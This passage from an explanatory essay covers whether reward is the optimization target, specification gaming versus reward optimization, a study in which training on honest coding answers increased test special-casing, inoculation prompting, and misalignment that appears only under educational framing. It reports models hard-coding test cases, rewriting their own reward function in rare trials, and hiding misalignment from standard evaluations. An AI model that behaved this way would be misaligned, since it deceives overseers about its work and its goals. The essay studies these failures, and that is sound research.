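Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those are probably about trash. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but its training hasn't strengthened any tendency to act to get the button pressed. Turner also responds to the objection that training selects for high reward, arguing that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the goal or, if the goal is the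 only red object, reaching red things.

A note added to *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2023 restricts its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which don't plan with a model of the environment. Turner also wrote that he hadn't analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, as it now usually does, and he accepted that some algorithms might produce reward optimizers.

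The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that the restriction to model-free methods doesn't help, because such a method can train a network that itself learns and plans. Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after the experimenter stops training and swaps the rewards. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input switches levers after a few failures, although its weights are frozen.

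Such a network can act as if it were applying Bayes' rule. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds that a swap has just happened start at 1 to 100. Each failure multiplies those odds by 4, so after four failures in a row a swap is more likely than not.

The example shows that model-free training can produce a system that tracks reward. It doesn't show a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because getting reward is the whole task and the two never conflict. Other critics pointed to systems that search for reward by design. AlphaZero, for example, plans its moves in board games using estimates of who will win. One critic argued that any sufficiently capable agent that chooses actions by predicting their consequences would come to optimize reward.

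Turner later responded to people who thought the spread of reward hacking had refuted him by distinguishing two behaviors that go by that name. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test outputs into its code. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function. Turner says almost all the observed cases are specification gaming. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model in stages into modifying its own reward function, which by his count it did in 8 of 33,000 trials. However, that model was much less capable than current agents, so the result is weak evidence about them.

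Turner also changed his mind about when reward could become a system's main goal. He had argued that this could happen only early in training, before the system knew what reward was. Language models already have the concept from pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. This is hard to test because a model that writes "to get higher reward" may only mean doing the task well.

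### Correct answers that taught cheating

Turner suggested an experiment to test whether training can go wrong even when it rewards only good results. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, coding problems along with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass it only by treating that input as a special case, which counted as a hack.

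The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept only the honest ones, and checked these with a second model and by hand, which left 146 examples. Sampling ten times let them include problems on which the model often hacked. If a model hacks a problem 90% of the time, ten tries still produce at least one honest answer about 65% of the time.

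The team then trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these examples in two ways. When they kept the original prompt, the model hacked less on new problems of the same kind. When they removed the encouragement to hack from the training prompts, it hacked more than before training, even though every final answer in the training data was honest.

The likely cause is the reasoning written before the answers. Half of the reasoning mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Without the encouragement, the model was learning to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to. The same examples also raised hacking in GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, they reduced hacking, but by less than training with the original prompt did.

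Turner counts the result as a success for the view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. The result more directly supports the narrower claim that training strengthens the written reasoning a model imitates. The labels were perfect only for the final answers, but the model also imitated the reasoning, so the training signal did favor text about passing tests. One commenter noted that strengthening written reasoning differs from strengthening the hidden computation that produced it. Training on the answers alone would help to separate the two, but Azarbal and colleagues hadn't done that. They also tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and a comment on the post points out that the training data and the test differed because hacks were removed only from the training data.

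### The same answers with a different prompt

Inoculation prompting uses the effect of prompts in the opposite direction. Developers add a request for bad behavior to the training data and remove it when people use the model, hoping the model learns to behave badly only when asked. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes using prompts such as "Show malice in your answers" while training on potentially harmful text. The method suppressed other bad traits in the data more strongly when the loss covered both the prompt and the answer than when it covered the answer alone.

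*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that framing training data this way can hide a problem instead of removing it. Earlier research showed that training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned on unrelated questions. The effect seemed to disappear if the users in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting the code, such as teaching. *Conditional misalignment* tested GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version of the data. They looked aligned in standard tests, but became misaligned when the test prompts had a similar educational framing.

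A grader who looked only at the code would give the same verdict with or without the educational framing. But the training signal also includes the context of each answer, and a model can learn to behave differently in different contexts. An account of which behaviors training rewarded is therefore incomplete unless it includes the contexts in which they were rewarded.

### What remains of the split

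Sorting failures by what the updates favored avoids having to settle the base objective:

| Unwanted result | Did the updates favor it? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers with apologies | Yes, through the reward model | Correcting the reward model |
| Long wrong answers under GRPO | Yes, through the division by length | Removing the division |
| Heading for red objects | Yes, but no more than heading for doors | Mazes with blue doors |
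| An output of 1.67 instead of 1 | Yes, through the optimizer, not the loss | A second example or another optimizer |
| Hacking after training on honest code | Not in the answers, but in the reasoning | Keeping the original prompt in training |

Developers can still ask the two questions behind the original split between outer and inner alignment, which are whether training favored something they didn't want and whether a model that did well in training behaves badly in new situations. They can answer both by comparing behavior with what people want, without assigning a score to every possible prompt. The questions are worth keeping separate because a correct reward doesn't guarantee good behavior in new situations.

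Not every failure can be classified as either outer or inner. In the GRPO row, the reward was correct, the model needn't have any objective of its own, and the fault was in the update. A change to the reward program that affects no update can also move the red-door row from inner to outer.

Inner alignment in its full sense still applies to a model that searches for ways to achieve a goal, if its developers have a reward they would be happy to see it pursue everywhere. If a language model's developers never wanted it to minimize cross-entropy, its alignment depends on whether its goals match theirs, and a mismatch between its goals and its loss isn't a failure in itself.
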